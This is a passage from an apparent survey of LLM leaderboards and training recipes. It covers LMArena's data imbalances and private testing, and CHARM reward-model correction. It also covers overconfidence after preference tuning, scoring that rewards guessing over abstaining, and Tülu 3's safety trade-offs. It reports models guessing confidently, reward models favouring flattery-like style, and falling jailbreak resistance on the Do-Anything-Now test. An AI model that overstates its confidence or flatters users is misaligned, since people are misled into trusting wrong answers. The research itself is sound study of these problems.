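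Whether the split is unfair depends on what is compared. About half of the 243 models were open. A rough calculation from these shares gives the average closed model 0.52% of the data, the average open-weight model 0.36% and the average fully open-source model 0.22%. Organizations differed much more. Meta, an open developer, had about 671,000 battles, while the Allen Institute had 22,000.

One cause is that Arena shows some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in about 34% of battles, compared with 3.4% for the Allen Institute's. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. This is sensible for a website, but it lets developers already at the top learn the most about voters.

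Hosting adds to the imbalance because a company that runs a model on its own servers sees every request Arena sends to it. When a third party hosts the model, as often happens with open weights, the developer must rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the model's battles.

These requests are useful for training because some of them recur. In Cohere's data, 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. The requests also cover an unusual mix of subjects. One public set of 33,000 Arena conversations contains dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

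The full results of Singh and colleagues' training experiment give an idea of how much such data helps. A GPT-4o judge compared three versions of a seven-billion-parameter model with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Almost three quarters of the gain came with the first 30%, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The researchers report the full increase as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena objected that a test with fixed prompts and an AI judge is not evidence about human votes.

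This correction is fair, because a judge may reward imitation that people would see through. But Arena's researchers had recommended Arena-Hard for predicting Arena's ranking, so training on data that raises a model's Arena-Hard score this much would probably also win it at least some votes.

### Retired models and what both sides changed

Arena also stops showing old models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost disappeared from battles, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. This had happened to about 88% of open-weight models, 89% of fully open-source ones and 80% of closed ones.

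A retired model keeps its old score while visitors' requests change. The share of requests in English, for example, fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian but was retired early cannot benefit from the newer requests. In the researchers' simulation, removing one of four models halfway through changed the order of the others. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly.

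Singh and colleagues also wanted LMArena to publish every private score and limit each company to a fixed number of private versions, for example three at a time. LMArena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the model's score provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. This reduces the role of luck but still lets a company choose its most popular version in private. In the abstract of the late 2025 NeurIPS version of their paper, Singh and colleagues no longer name the companies and write only that one provider tested 27 versions before one of them took second place. They kept the estimated data shares and the 112% figure.

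### CHARM and training on the score itself

Developers can use Arena's scores as a training signal, as well as training on its requests. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025) assumed that a good reward model should rank models as Arena's voters do. The five reward models they tested mostly did, but scored some preference-tuned models far too high. The largest error was for the Gemma model that Meng and colleagues had tuned with SimPO, which sometimes outscored models that Arena's voters clearly preferred.

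CHARM corrects this with one number. The researchers had the SimPO model and GPT-4o mini answer the same 20,000 requests, and a reward model scored both. The models' Arena scores imply a win rate P for the SimPO model. CHARM looks for the adjustment Δ to its rewards that makes the reward model agree:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\big(s_i^{O}+\Delta-s_i^{R}\big)\approx P$$

Here s_i^O is the reward for the SimPO model's answer to request i, s_i^R is the reward for GPT-4o mini's answer, and N is the number of requests. Suppose the SimPO model leads by 3 on one request, leads by 1 on a second and trails by 1 on a third. The average of σ(3), σ(1) and σ(−1) is 65%. If Arena's scores imply only 42%, adding a Δ of −1.5 to each lead brings the average to about 42%. The leads become 1.5, −0.5 and −2.5, so the preferred answer changes only for the second request. The researchers then trained the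 reward model further on the pairs with their new labels.

The correction does not depend on the content of the answers. If the SimPO model had won the middle request because it was right and GPT-4o mini was wrong, the new label would favour the wrong answer. Even so, the correction raised the scores of the five reward models by an average of 0.74 points on RM-Bench, a test in which a reward model has to pick the better of two similar answers, though one model got slightly worse. The reward model Skywork improved from 69.9% to 71.5% overall, and from 68.7% to 73.9% on ordinary chat. Further training on the old labels gave it only 70.0% overall.

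More surprisingly, the correction reversed Skywork's preference for emoji and bold text. Preferred answers in the training pairs had contained 2.38 times as many emoji as rejected ones, but afterwards they contained only about 0.6 times as many. Arena's voters like emoji, but this reward model evidently rewarded them much more than the voters did. Zhu and colleagues therefore used human votes to remove a bias towards decoration that automatic preference scoring had left in the training pairs. The preference for longer answers hardly changed, and the preference for exclamation marks grew a little.

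Zhu and colleagues also used the corrected labels for DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about form, rose by 0.9 to 2.8 points, depending on how strictly the test counts. DPO with the old labels barely raised the score. They did not test whether the tuned model became more sycophantic or lost justified refusals. The reward models' results on the safety part of RM-Bench changed by less than half a point, which is mildly reassuring. Still, because the method aims at agreement with Arena, a preference that voters and the reward model already share, such as a liking for flattery, would stay in the training data.

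### Arena's new rules

Arena changed its own procedures repeatedly in the year after the dispute:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | Keeps only a limited number of copies of very common requests, which removes about 10% of votes, and drops conversations in which the visitor tries to identify the model |
| 23 July 2025 | Calculates margins of error with a new formula and gives less weight to pairings that occur very often |
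| 17 September 2025 | Removes votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns |
| 18 September 2025 | Marks the score of a model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until it has enough new votes |
| 5 November 2025 | Adds an Expert ranking based on the most demanding 5.5% of requests, and eight rankings by occupation |
| 13 January 2026 | Applies the vote filters more consistently, with little effect on the order |
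| 12 May 2026 | Counts votes from ordinary one-model chats that Arena turns into battles |

Several of these changes address complaints in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Removing repeated requests makes it less useful to train on last month's questions, and the new weights partly make up for showing some models more often. LMArena added the "preliminary" tag to keep its promise about new votes. The changelog, which runs to October 2026, does not mention a limit on private versions or the publication of their scores.

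The Expert ranking comes closer to changing what a model must be good at. A visitor who asks a detailed question about law or medicine is more likely to notice a wrong answer than one who asks for a joke. But visitors still vote for the answer they prefer, and even an expert can miss an error outside their field.

Since March 2026, Arena had turned 10% of chats with a single model into battles between two randomly chosen models. The change of May 2026 also revealed that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena now corrects for both biases. The second suggests that people reward an answer partly for sounding familiar, which would give developers a reason to copy the style of popular models. Arena did not rank models on failures such as deception and unauthorized actions until October 2026, when it added the Alignment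 Index.

In April 2025, LMArena announced that it was forming a company to pay for improvements and pledged to remain neutral and open to everyone. Five months later, it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives model developers and other companies detailed analyses of how users judge their models. In *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, Constantin (2026) reported in June 2026 that the company's annualized revenue had reached $100 million, more than three times the December figure. This revenue may not recur because customers pay by use.

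Some of the companies that Arena ranks are therefore also its customers. This creates a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that Arena has changed anyone's score. It seems more likely that developers who can pay for detailed analyses learn exactly which answers lose votes and can train their next models accordingly. The makers of small open models have to work that out from public data.

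## 2024 to 2026: confidence, guessing and calibration

Votes measure which tone people like, but not whether a model is usually right when it sounds sure. Researchers test that by comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy on questions that have known answers. These tests suggest that preference tuning often makes open models overconfident.

### How to measure calibration

On multiple-choice questions, researchers usually read the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D, rescale them to add up to one, and take the largest as the model's confidence. They can also prompt the model for a confidence rating, for example from 0 to 10.

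The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). A program sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here B_m is the set of answers in bin m, |B_m| is their number, n is the number of all answers, acc is the share that are correct and conf is the average confidence. Suppose a model answers ten questions:

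| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 20 points | 8 points |
| 75% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 25 points | 10 points |
| 55% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 5 points | 1 point |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 19%. The model is overconfident in every bin, so the ECE equals its average confidence (79%) minus its accuracy (60%).

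A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that gives each of four options 25% and picks at random has an ECE of zero. Studies therefore also report accuracy. Some add the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% if the confidence carries no information.

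### Before and after preference tuning

The best-known early evidence comes from OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report", published in March 2023, which plotted confidence against accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model's confidence matched its accuracy well, but the tuned model's did not. Competition on Arena and AlpacaEval can't explain this loss of calibration, because both opened in the two months after the report.

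*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprinted the plot and explained why a pretrained model tends to be calibrated. If a model gives too much probability to the texts it considers likely, scaling those probabilities down a little would lower its training loss. Since training minimizes this loss, it should remove most errors that a simple rescaling can fix.

Preference tuning uses a different loss, which lacks this correction. Preference datasets usually record one choice per pair. If seven in ten people would prefer answer A to answer B and the recorded choice is A, the DPO loss keeps falling as the model moves towards A, even past 70%. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. They think it carries over to multiple-choice exams, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is correct.

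Researchers measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of four open models on questions from MMLU and two other tests. The error was 14.2% for Vicuna-7B, 15.6% for OLMo 2, 19.5% for the Tülu version of Llama 3.1 and 20.1% for a version of Mistral 7B tuned with DPO. They call poor calibration a universal issue among preference-tuned models, but they chose these four for their poor calibration. They left out Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B, which did decently in their tests. They also describe Vicuna as a product of reinforcement learning, although LMSYS made it by instruction tuning on shared ChatGPT conversations. Vicuna's error suggests that a model can become overconfident just by imitating a chatbot.

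Comparing successive stages of the same model gives better evidence. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) examined OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers published a version from each stage of post-training. It measured overconfidence as a version's average confidence minus its accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions. Overconfidence was on average 9.3 percentage points higher after preference tuning than in the instruction-tuned versions before it, with a margin of error of less than one point for these models and questions. But the four recipes are related, and two are nearly identical, so the result is weaker evidence about open models in general than it would be if the recipes were independent.

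Models also state higher confidence after preference tuning. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) asked models to answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Tülu 2 7B gave ratings across much of the scale, but after PPO or DPO the ratings were mostly high.

High confidence ratings are harmless if the answers have improved as much. Leng and colleagues' results on calibration are mixed, although they write that PPO made it worse. When the models answered without reasoning first, Llama's expected calibration error fell on four of six tests after PPO, while Mistral's rose on five of six, mostly by small amounts. Both models were badly calibrated on GSM8K's maths problems even before PPO, with an error of 86%, because they were nearly always sure but got only about one answer in ten right.

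### What happens to hedged answers

A developer who wants a model to admit doubt needs training data and judges that don't penalize it for doing so. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) investigated where overconfident wording comes from. They asked nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic 284 exam questions, using 49 prompts, most of which asked the models to express how sure they were. About 20% of the answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. The confident answers were wrong 47% of the time and the doubtful ones 68%, so the wording gave some indication of whether an answer was right, but far too little for a reader to trust "I'm certain".

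Leaving out doubt has much the same effect on readers as claiming certainty. Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people whether they would rely on an AI system for the capitals of obscure countries or look them up. The participants saw only the beginning of each reply. They relied on replies with plain openings such as "The answer is" about 90% of the time, as often as on those that began "I'm sure it's". When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

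Zhou and colleagues then compared models from different stages of training. Base models expressed doubt more often than certainty, and models tuned with human feedback did the reverse. To see where the change came from, they searched four public preference datasets for both kinds of wording. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. When a doubtful text was paired with a plain one, annotators preferred the doubtful text 9% less often than the plain one. They didn't favour expressions of certainty either, since these were also slightly more common in rejected texts.

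This tendency is weak and may be partly justified, since writers who express doubt often know less. But an open reward model trained on these datasets showed the same tendency very strongly. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capitals with replies built from 30 common phrases. Plain replies received an average reward of 4.03, replies expressing certainty 0.82 and replies expressing doubt −1.86. Under the formula that reward models use, the gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful replies means that the plain reply should be preferred more than 99% of the time. The gap is so large partly because the replies were very short and differed in little else. Still, the result resembles what Singhal and colleagues found for length, where reward models readily learned a slight bias in their data.

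Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models prefer an answer that states high confidence when the rest of the answer is identical. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test for reward models, and added a line to each answer stating a random confidence, either from 0 to 3 or from 7 to 10. When reward models compared two copies of an answer that differed only in this number, they consistently preferred the copy with the high number, even if RewardBench marks that answer as the worse of its pair. Tülu 2, whose DPO training makes it an implicit reward model, did the same. Because the copies were otherwise identical, the models can't have rejected the doubtful ones for being worse answers. When the better answer in a pair had the low number and the worse answer had the high one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without the numbers.

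LLM judges have a similar bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes EMBER, a test with two parts. In one, a judge receives a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decides whether the model was right. In the other, it picks the correct answer from a pair. GPT-4o added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to the answers without changing their content, and people checked the results. The table shows how often five judges decided correctly. The first two columns cover correct answers that GPT-4 had written:

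| Judge | Correct answer, plain | Correct answer, hedged | Pair, both plain | Pair, only the correct answer hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

When correct answers contained a hedge, Llama 3 8B marked more than half of them wrong, even though it was given the reference answer. GPT-4 Turbo, the usual judge for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, was the most robust in the first part and lost 6.6 points in the second. The leaderboards' judge therefore penalised hedging less than many of the cheaper judges that a small team might use to label its data.

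A further experiment did not require either answer in a pair to be wrong. Llama 3 70B rated GPT-4o's answers above GPT-3.5 Turbo's in 58.6% of comparisons. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers only, that figure fell to 22.8%. A developer who saw such a drop without reading the answers would conclude that the model had become much worse.

Nine people who did EMBER's first task on a sample of 100 answers showed no such bias. They were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues' finding about annotators, but the tasks differ. EMBER's participants had the reference answer and only had to say whether the model was right. Annotators and Arena voters, who compare two answers for general quality, often don't know the right one and may well take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge.

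### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the birthday of their first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They attribute such errors to two causes, the first of which is pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only by reading it, and it can't reliably tell a true date it has rarely seen from a false one. Under their assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But a tuned model could avoid these errors by saying it doesn't know.

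They attribute models' continued guessing to how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess never scores worse than abstaining, however unlikely it is to be right. A model that is 20% sure of an answer averages 0.2 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining. If each wrong answer loses three points, the same guess averages 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3, or −2.2 points, and the model should abstain.

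Kalai and colleagues propose to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the question, and set the penalty for an error at t/(1 − t). Answering then pays only if the model's chance of being right is above t. For a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 (their text says 2, but their formula gives 3). These are the average scores for answering at different levels of confidence:

| Confidence | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
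|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others right. The model that guesses gets about 68 right, so it leads the one that abstains by about eight points on an ordinary leaderboard. With a penalty of three points per error, its 32 or so wrong answers lower its score to about −28, while the model that abstains still scores 60.

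To see how common ordinary scoring is, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten tests from well-known leaderboards:

| Test | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, BIG-Bench Hard | None |
| MATH (level 5), Omni-MATH | None |
| IFEval | None |
| SWE-bench (software repairs) | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | None |
| WildBench (real users' requests, marked by a language model) | Partial |

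Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its grading instructions give 3 or 4 points out of 10 to an answer that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair answer with factual errors. All six tests on the second Open LLM Leaderboard are in this table, so after Hugging Face dropped TruthfulQA, an open model could not raise its score there by answering "I don't know". Humanity's Last Exam does report a calibration error next to its main score, and that error was above 70% for most models.

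The survey leaves out Arena, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which most open developers tuned their chat models for. None of the three has a fixed rule for scoring abstention, but Pasch's data on technical refusals and the EMBER experiments suggest that voters and judges penalize it.

### Objections to the guessing account

Kalai and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rewards guessing, but they don't test whether it has made any model guess more. An experiment could test this by training copies of one model under different scoring rules and comparing how often they abstain. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, and blaming the tests is convenient for a company whose models give false answers. Their affiliation doesn't affect the proof, but it is a reason to run the experiment.

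The argument also applies unevenly to the leaderboards that open developers cared about. Much of the first Open LLM Leaderboard scored a model on which of four answer letters it gave the highest probability, so the model couldn't abstain, and its confidence in that letter didn't affect its score. This scoring gives developers no reason to preserve calibration, but it doesn't reward overconfidence either. The incentive to guess arises on tests where the model writes its own answer, such as GSM8K.

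*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that wrong answers need not come from random guessing, since models also reproduce common misconceptions. A model that has learned a myth may assign it 95% confidence, and would then answer incorrectly even under a penalty of nine. Penalised scoring helps only if the model's confidence is already roughly accurate, and preference tuning tends to make it less so.

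Moon tested whether open models follow a confidence threshold stated in the question. He used 1,000 short factual questions and 12 versions of the four models, three from each recipe. At a threshold of 75%, with three points deducted for each error, every version scored worse than it would have by always abstaining. Their averages ranged from −1.08 to −0.23 points per question.

Adding one line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the confidence threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but it lowered the rate by 0.8 points. The models were reacting to the mention of abstaining and hardly at all to the threshold, so the higher rate doesn't show that they had become more cautious.

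Moon then removed the need for the model to judge its own confidence. He showed it an answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average was 0.037. Models with three to eight billion parameters evidently need more than a better-worded test. Kalai and colleagues expect the benefit to come once developers train for the new scores, so this result doesn't refute them. But Moon's attempt to train OLMo 3 on the rule had limited success. The model did not consistently follow thresholds it hadn't seen in training, and a second version trained on four thresholds instead of two still failed the test he had set in advance.

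### Repairs and their price

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities less extreme by the same rule. It divides the logarithms of the probabilities by a number T, converts the results back to probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. With two options and T at 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Moon cites a study from 2022 in which models trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated until researchers adjusted T. Much of the information about what the model knows therefore seems to survive preference tuning. But temperature scaling changes only the probabilities that a program reads, so it doesn't help a user who sees only the text "The answer is Paris".

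Xiao and colleagues went further and tuned their four models again, on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with correct answers. Their idea was that a model which learns more about a subject puts less confidence in wrong options. They then checked the models on 2,000 other questions from the same tests, and on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard:

| Model | ECE before | ECE with temperature scaling | ECE after new tuning | AlpacaEval, before and after tuning | Arena-Hard, before and after tuning |
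|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu) | 19.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% | 21.4 / 22.6 | 44.6 / 45.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 2.6 / 2.6 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 24.2 / 22.9 | 19.4 / 19.2 |
| Mistral 7B (DPO) | 20.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 26.0 / 26.8 | 18.9 / 18.3 |

The error fell by about two thirds or more in every model, and no win rate fell by more than 1.3 points. Part of the improvement comes from practice on the same kind of question. On ARC's science questions, which were not in the training data, the Tülu model's error fell from 12.1% to 6.9%, no better than with temperature scaling.

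A variant that also trained the models to predict the text of the questions raised the Tülu model's accuracy on the familiar tests from 62% to 83%, but its accuracy on ARC rose by less than two points, and its ECE was 9.0%. A team that chose between the two versions by their scores on the familiar tests would have picked the one with worse calibration and hardly any more general knowledge.

Leng and colleagues tried to repair the reward instead. One of their methods, PPO-C, asks the model to state its confidence during training, removes that statement, and has the reward model score the bare answer. It then adjusts the score:

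$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

Here r̂ is the reward for the bare answer, r̄ is a running average of recent rewards and s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose an answer scores 1 when the recent average is 2. A stated confidence of 0.9 lowers the reward to 0.2, while a stated confidence of 0.1 raises it to 1.8. For an answer that scores above the average, high confidence raises the reward. The method needs no answer key, but it uses the reward model's score as a substitute for correctness, so a false answer that is convincing enough to score well would still train the model to state high confidence in it.

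On the common-sense questions, PPO-C cut Llama 3's ECE from 17.3% to 4.6%. Llama 3's MT-Bench score fell from 8.00 to 7.87 and its Arena-Hard score from 14.6% to 13.7%, while Mistral's scores on both benchmarks rose slightly. A second method, PPO-M, retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. On the same questions, it reduced Llama 3's ECE less than PPO-C did, to 12.1%, but reduced Mistral's slightly more. PPO-M lowered each model's Arena-Hard score by about half a point.

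The researchers also built the second idea into DPO. Mistral's error on the common-sense questions fell from 17.7% to 5.1%, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 13.4% to 15.9%. Ordinary DPO on the same additional data reduced the error to 11.6% and raised the Arena-Hard score to 14.3%, so the additional data accounts for part of both improvements.

These repairs lowered benchmark scores only a little, partly because their effect didn't appear in the answers being judged. The models state a confidence rating only on request, and the MT-Bench and Arena-Hard prompts don't include that request. A model that wrote "I'm not sure, but" in its everyday answers would probably lose many more points, as GPT-4o did in the experiment with added hedges. Zhou and colleagues recommend such unrequested expressions of doubt because users take a plain statement as a sign of certainty.

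Moon tested a method in which a program decides whether to give the model's answer. The program has the model answer a question, then asks it in a fresh conversation whether that answer is correct. It corrects the resulting probability using questions with known answers, and withholds the answer if the corrected probability is below a threshold. Raising the threshold can therefore never lead to more answers. With a threshold of 50%, this method clearly did better than telling the model that it may abstain. But with a threshold of 75%, it did worse when Moon made the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another. A developer would therefore need suitable questions with known answers for each use.

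### How much of the harm leaderboards explain

Preference training itself seems to cause most of the calibration loss in a model's probabilities. GPT-4 lost calibration before the chat rankings existed. The loss also appears on multiple-choice tests, where extra confidence earns no points, so developers had no reason to aim for it. The datasets in which Zhou and colleagues found the bias against doubt include two that are older than the rankings, WebGPT's comparisons and Anthropic's.

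Leaderboards probably worsened preference collapse by encouraging longer training. Tunstall and colleagues kept training Zephyr after it already ranked nearly every pair correctly, because its benchmark scores held up. At that point DPO mainly widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers, which would worsen the collapse. Measuring Zephyr's calibration after each pass through the training data would settle this, but nobody has published such a measurement.

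Leaderboards are more responsible for how models answer when they don't know than for poor calibration. A written test that gives no credit for abstaining rewards guessing, and a judge that marks down hedged answers rewards confident ones. A developer who trained a model out of both habits would fall in the rankings. But developers could have improved calibration with temperature scaling or Xiao and colleagues' new tuning method while losing almost no places. This suggests that poor calibration came more from neglect than from a hard trade-off, and the main public leaderboards gave developers no reason to check it.

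## 2024 to 2026: how open developers changed their training recipes

By late 2024, some open developers were dissatisfied with models that did well mainly in chat comparisons. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) wrote that Zephyr and their own Tülu 2 scored well on tests such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard but lagged in maths and in following precise instructions. They also noted that none of the top 50 models on Arena had released its post-training data. The team, mostly from the Allen Institute, tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and published the data, code and tests.

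### Twelve scores instead of one

The team used the unweighted average of twelve scores to guide its decisions. One score came from AlpacaEval 2, and another was itself the average of six safety tests. The other ten covered knowledge, reasoning, maths, programming, truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and following instructions about the form of a response (IFEval).

This average changed which tuning method looked best. In a trial on UltraFeedback, the instruction-tuned model averaged 55.7. Ordinary DPO lowered that to 55.2, and SimPO lowered it to 52.9 at best, although SimPO had greatly raised win rates in its developers' own tests. A version of DPO that divides each answer's change in log-probability by the answer's length reached 57.3, and the team adopted it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the team tried six settings for this version and only two for SimPO.

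Lambert and colleagues kept a second set of tests to see how far they had adapted to the ones they watched, and did not look at their models' scores on this set during development. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 83.2% on IFEval, which they had watched, but 27.8% on an unseen test with 52 new kinds of instruction. Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 fell almost as far, from 88.0% to 34.5%. The researchers concluded that models in general overfit to IFEval. But some of the new instructions, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, also look harder, so overfitting probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

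Tülu 3 70B led Meta's model by 49.8% to 33.4% on AlpacaEval 2 but trailed it by 42.3% to 45.6% on HREF, the unseen chat test. HREF is a new test that covers eleven kinds of request and uses human-written answers as references. Neither result is neutral. GPT-4 Turbo judges AlpacaEval 2, and the related GPT-4o labelled Tülu 3's preference pairs. HREF uses one Llama 3.1 model as its main judge and another as its baseline, which may favour Meta's model.

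To find leaked test questions, the team searched its training requests for runs of eight tokens that also occurred in a test question. It counted a question as leaked if such runs covered more than half of it. The search also caught maths problems that differed from a test problem only in their numbers. The team removed 11.3% of one public maths collection and 5.4% of a set of real chatbot conversations, and used a copy of UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA questions. Its scores dropped slightly as a result.

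The Allen Institute's next report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), argued that every developer should keep some tests unseen and declare which ones. But Tülu 3 had no unseen safety test, so nobody could check whether training had fitted its refusals to the six tests the team watched.

### Rewards from a checking program

After instruction tuning and preference tuning, Tülu 3 went through a third stage, which Lambert and colleagues named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It works like the last step of InstructGPT's training, except that a program checks the answer instead of a reward model predicting how much people would like it. For a request x and an answer y, the model earns

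$$R(x,y)=v(x,y)-\beta\,\text{KL},\qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}10 & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where KL measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point and β sets the penalty for that drift. Suppose a baker packs 96 rolls into boxes of eight. The model writes out its working, and the program takes the last number as the answer. If that number is 12, v is 10, and if it is 14, v is 0. For an instruction to write exactly three paragraphs, the program counts the paragraphs.

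A friendly opening or a well-formatted list does not increase the reward when a program checks the response, whereas training on preferences can reward both. The team also tried adding a reward model's score to the program's check, but the results became noisier, so it used the check alone.

However, verifiable rewards score a lucky guess the same as a sound solution, and "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues had objected to this kind of scoring in tests, and verifiable rewards apply it in training. It is unknown whether this made Tülu 3 guess more, because the team did not test calibration or abstention.

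The rewards also closely matched the benchmarks the team used to evaluate its models. About half of the 29,946 training prompts came from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, and the other half used the same types of instruction as IFEval. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH and 81.1% to 82.4% on IFEval. The team then released the version with the best results on MATH and IFEval. Tunstall and colleagues had chosen Zephyr's final version in much the same way, but with chat scores.

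### What AlpacaEval still rewarded

AlpacaEval 2 remained one of the tests by which the team chose its preference data. The next table follows it and the safety average through the three stages of training. It includes two models from Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's later project:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2: instruction tuning / preference tuning / final | Safety: instruction tuning / preference tuning / final |
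|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 12.4 / 33.5 / 34.5 | 93.1 / 87.2 / 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 26.3 / 49.6 / 49.8 | 94.4 / 89.0 / 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 30.4 / 49.8 / 51.4 | 87.7 / 85.5 / 86.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 42.2 / 69.7 / 59.8 | 92.1 / 88.9 / 89.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 69.1 / 78.6 / 69.1 | 64.8 / 65.3 / 83.6 |

Preference tuning raised the AlpacaEval win rate of all three Tülu 3 models and lowered their safety scores, but the average of twelve scores obscured the drop in safety. For the smallest model, a 21.1-point gain on AlpacaEval added 1.8 points to the average, while a 5.9-point drop in safety subtracted only 0.5. AlpacaEval alone accounted for more than 40% of the average's rise during preference tuning.

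Most of the lost safety was in resistance to jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model out of refusing. On a set of 300 such prompts called Do-Anything-Now, the smallest model's score fell from 88.3% after instruction tuning to 62.0% in the final model. On direct harmful requests, it fell only from 98.4% to 94.7%. On XSTest, which also counts needless refusals as errors, it rose from 90.4% to 93.3%. The final model was therefore slightly better at telling direct harmful requests from harmless ones, but much easier to jailbreak.

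Even so, Tülu 3 scored 85.5% overall on six safety tests, against 75.2% for Meta's chat model of the same size. This comparison may overstate Tülu 3's advantage, because its training data included two safety datasets whose creators also made two of the six tests and the classifier that graded the answers in all six.

NVIDIA's Nemotron, which the company tuned from Meta's finished 70-billion-parameter chat model, lost more on safety. In the Tülu team's tests, its AlpacaEval win rate was 66.1%, about twice the Meta model's 33.4%. But its safety average was 69.0%, down from 76.5%, and its score on the Do-Anything-Now jailbreak test was 36.3%, down from 80.0%.

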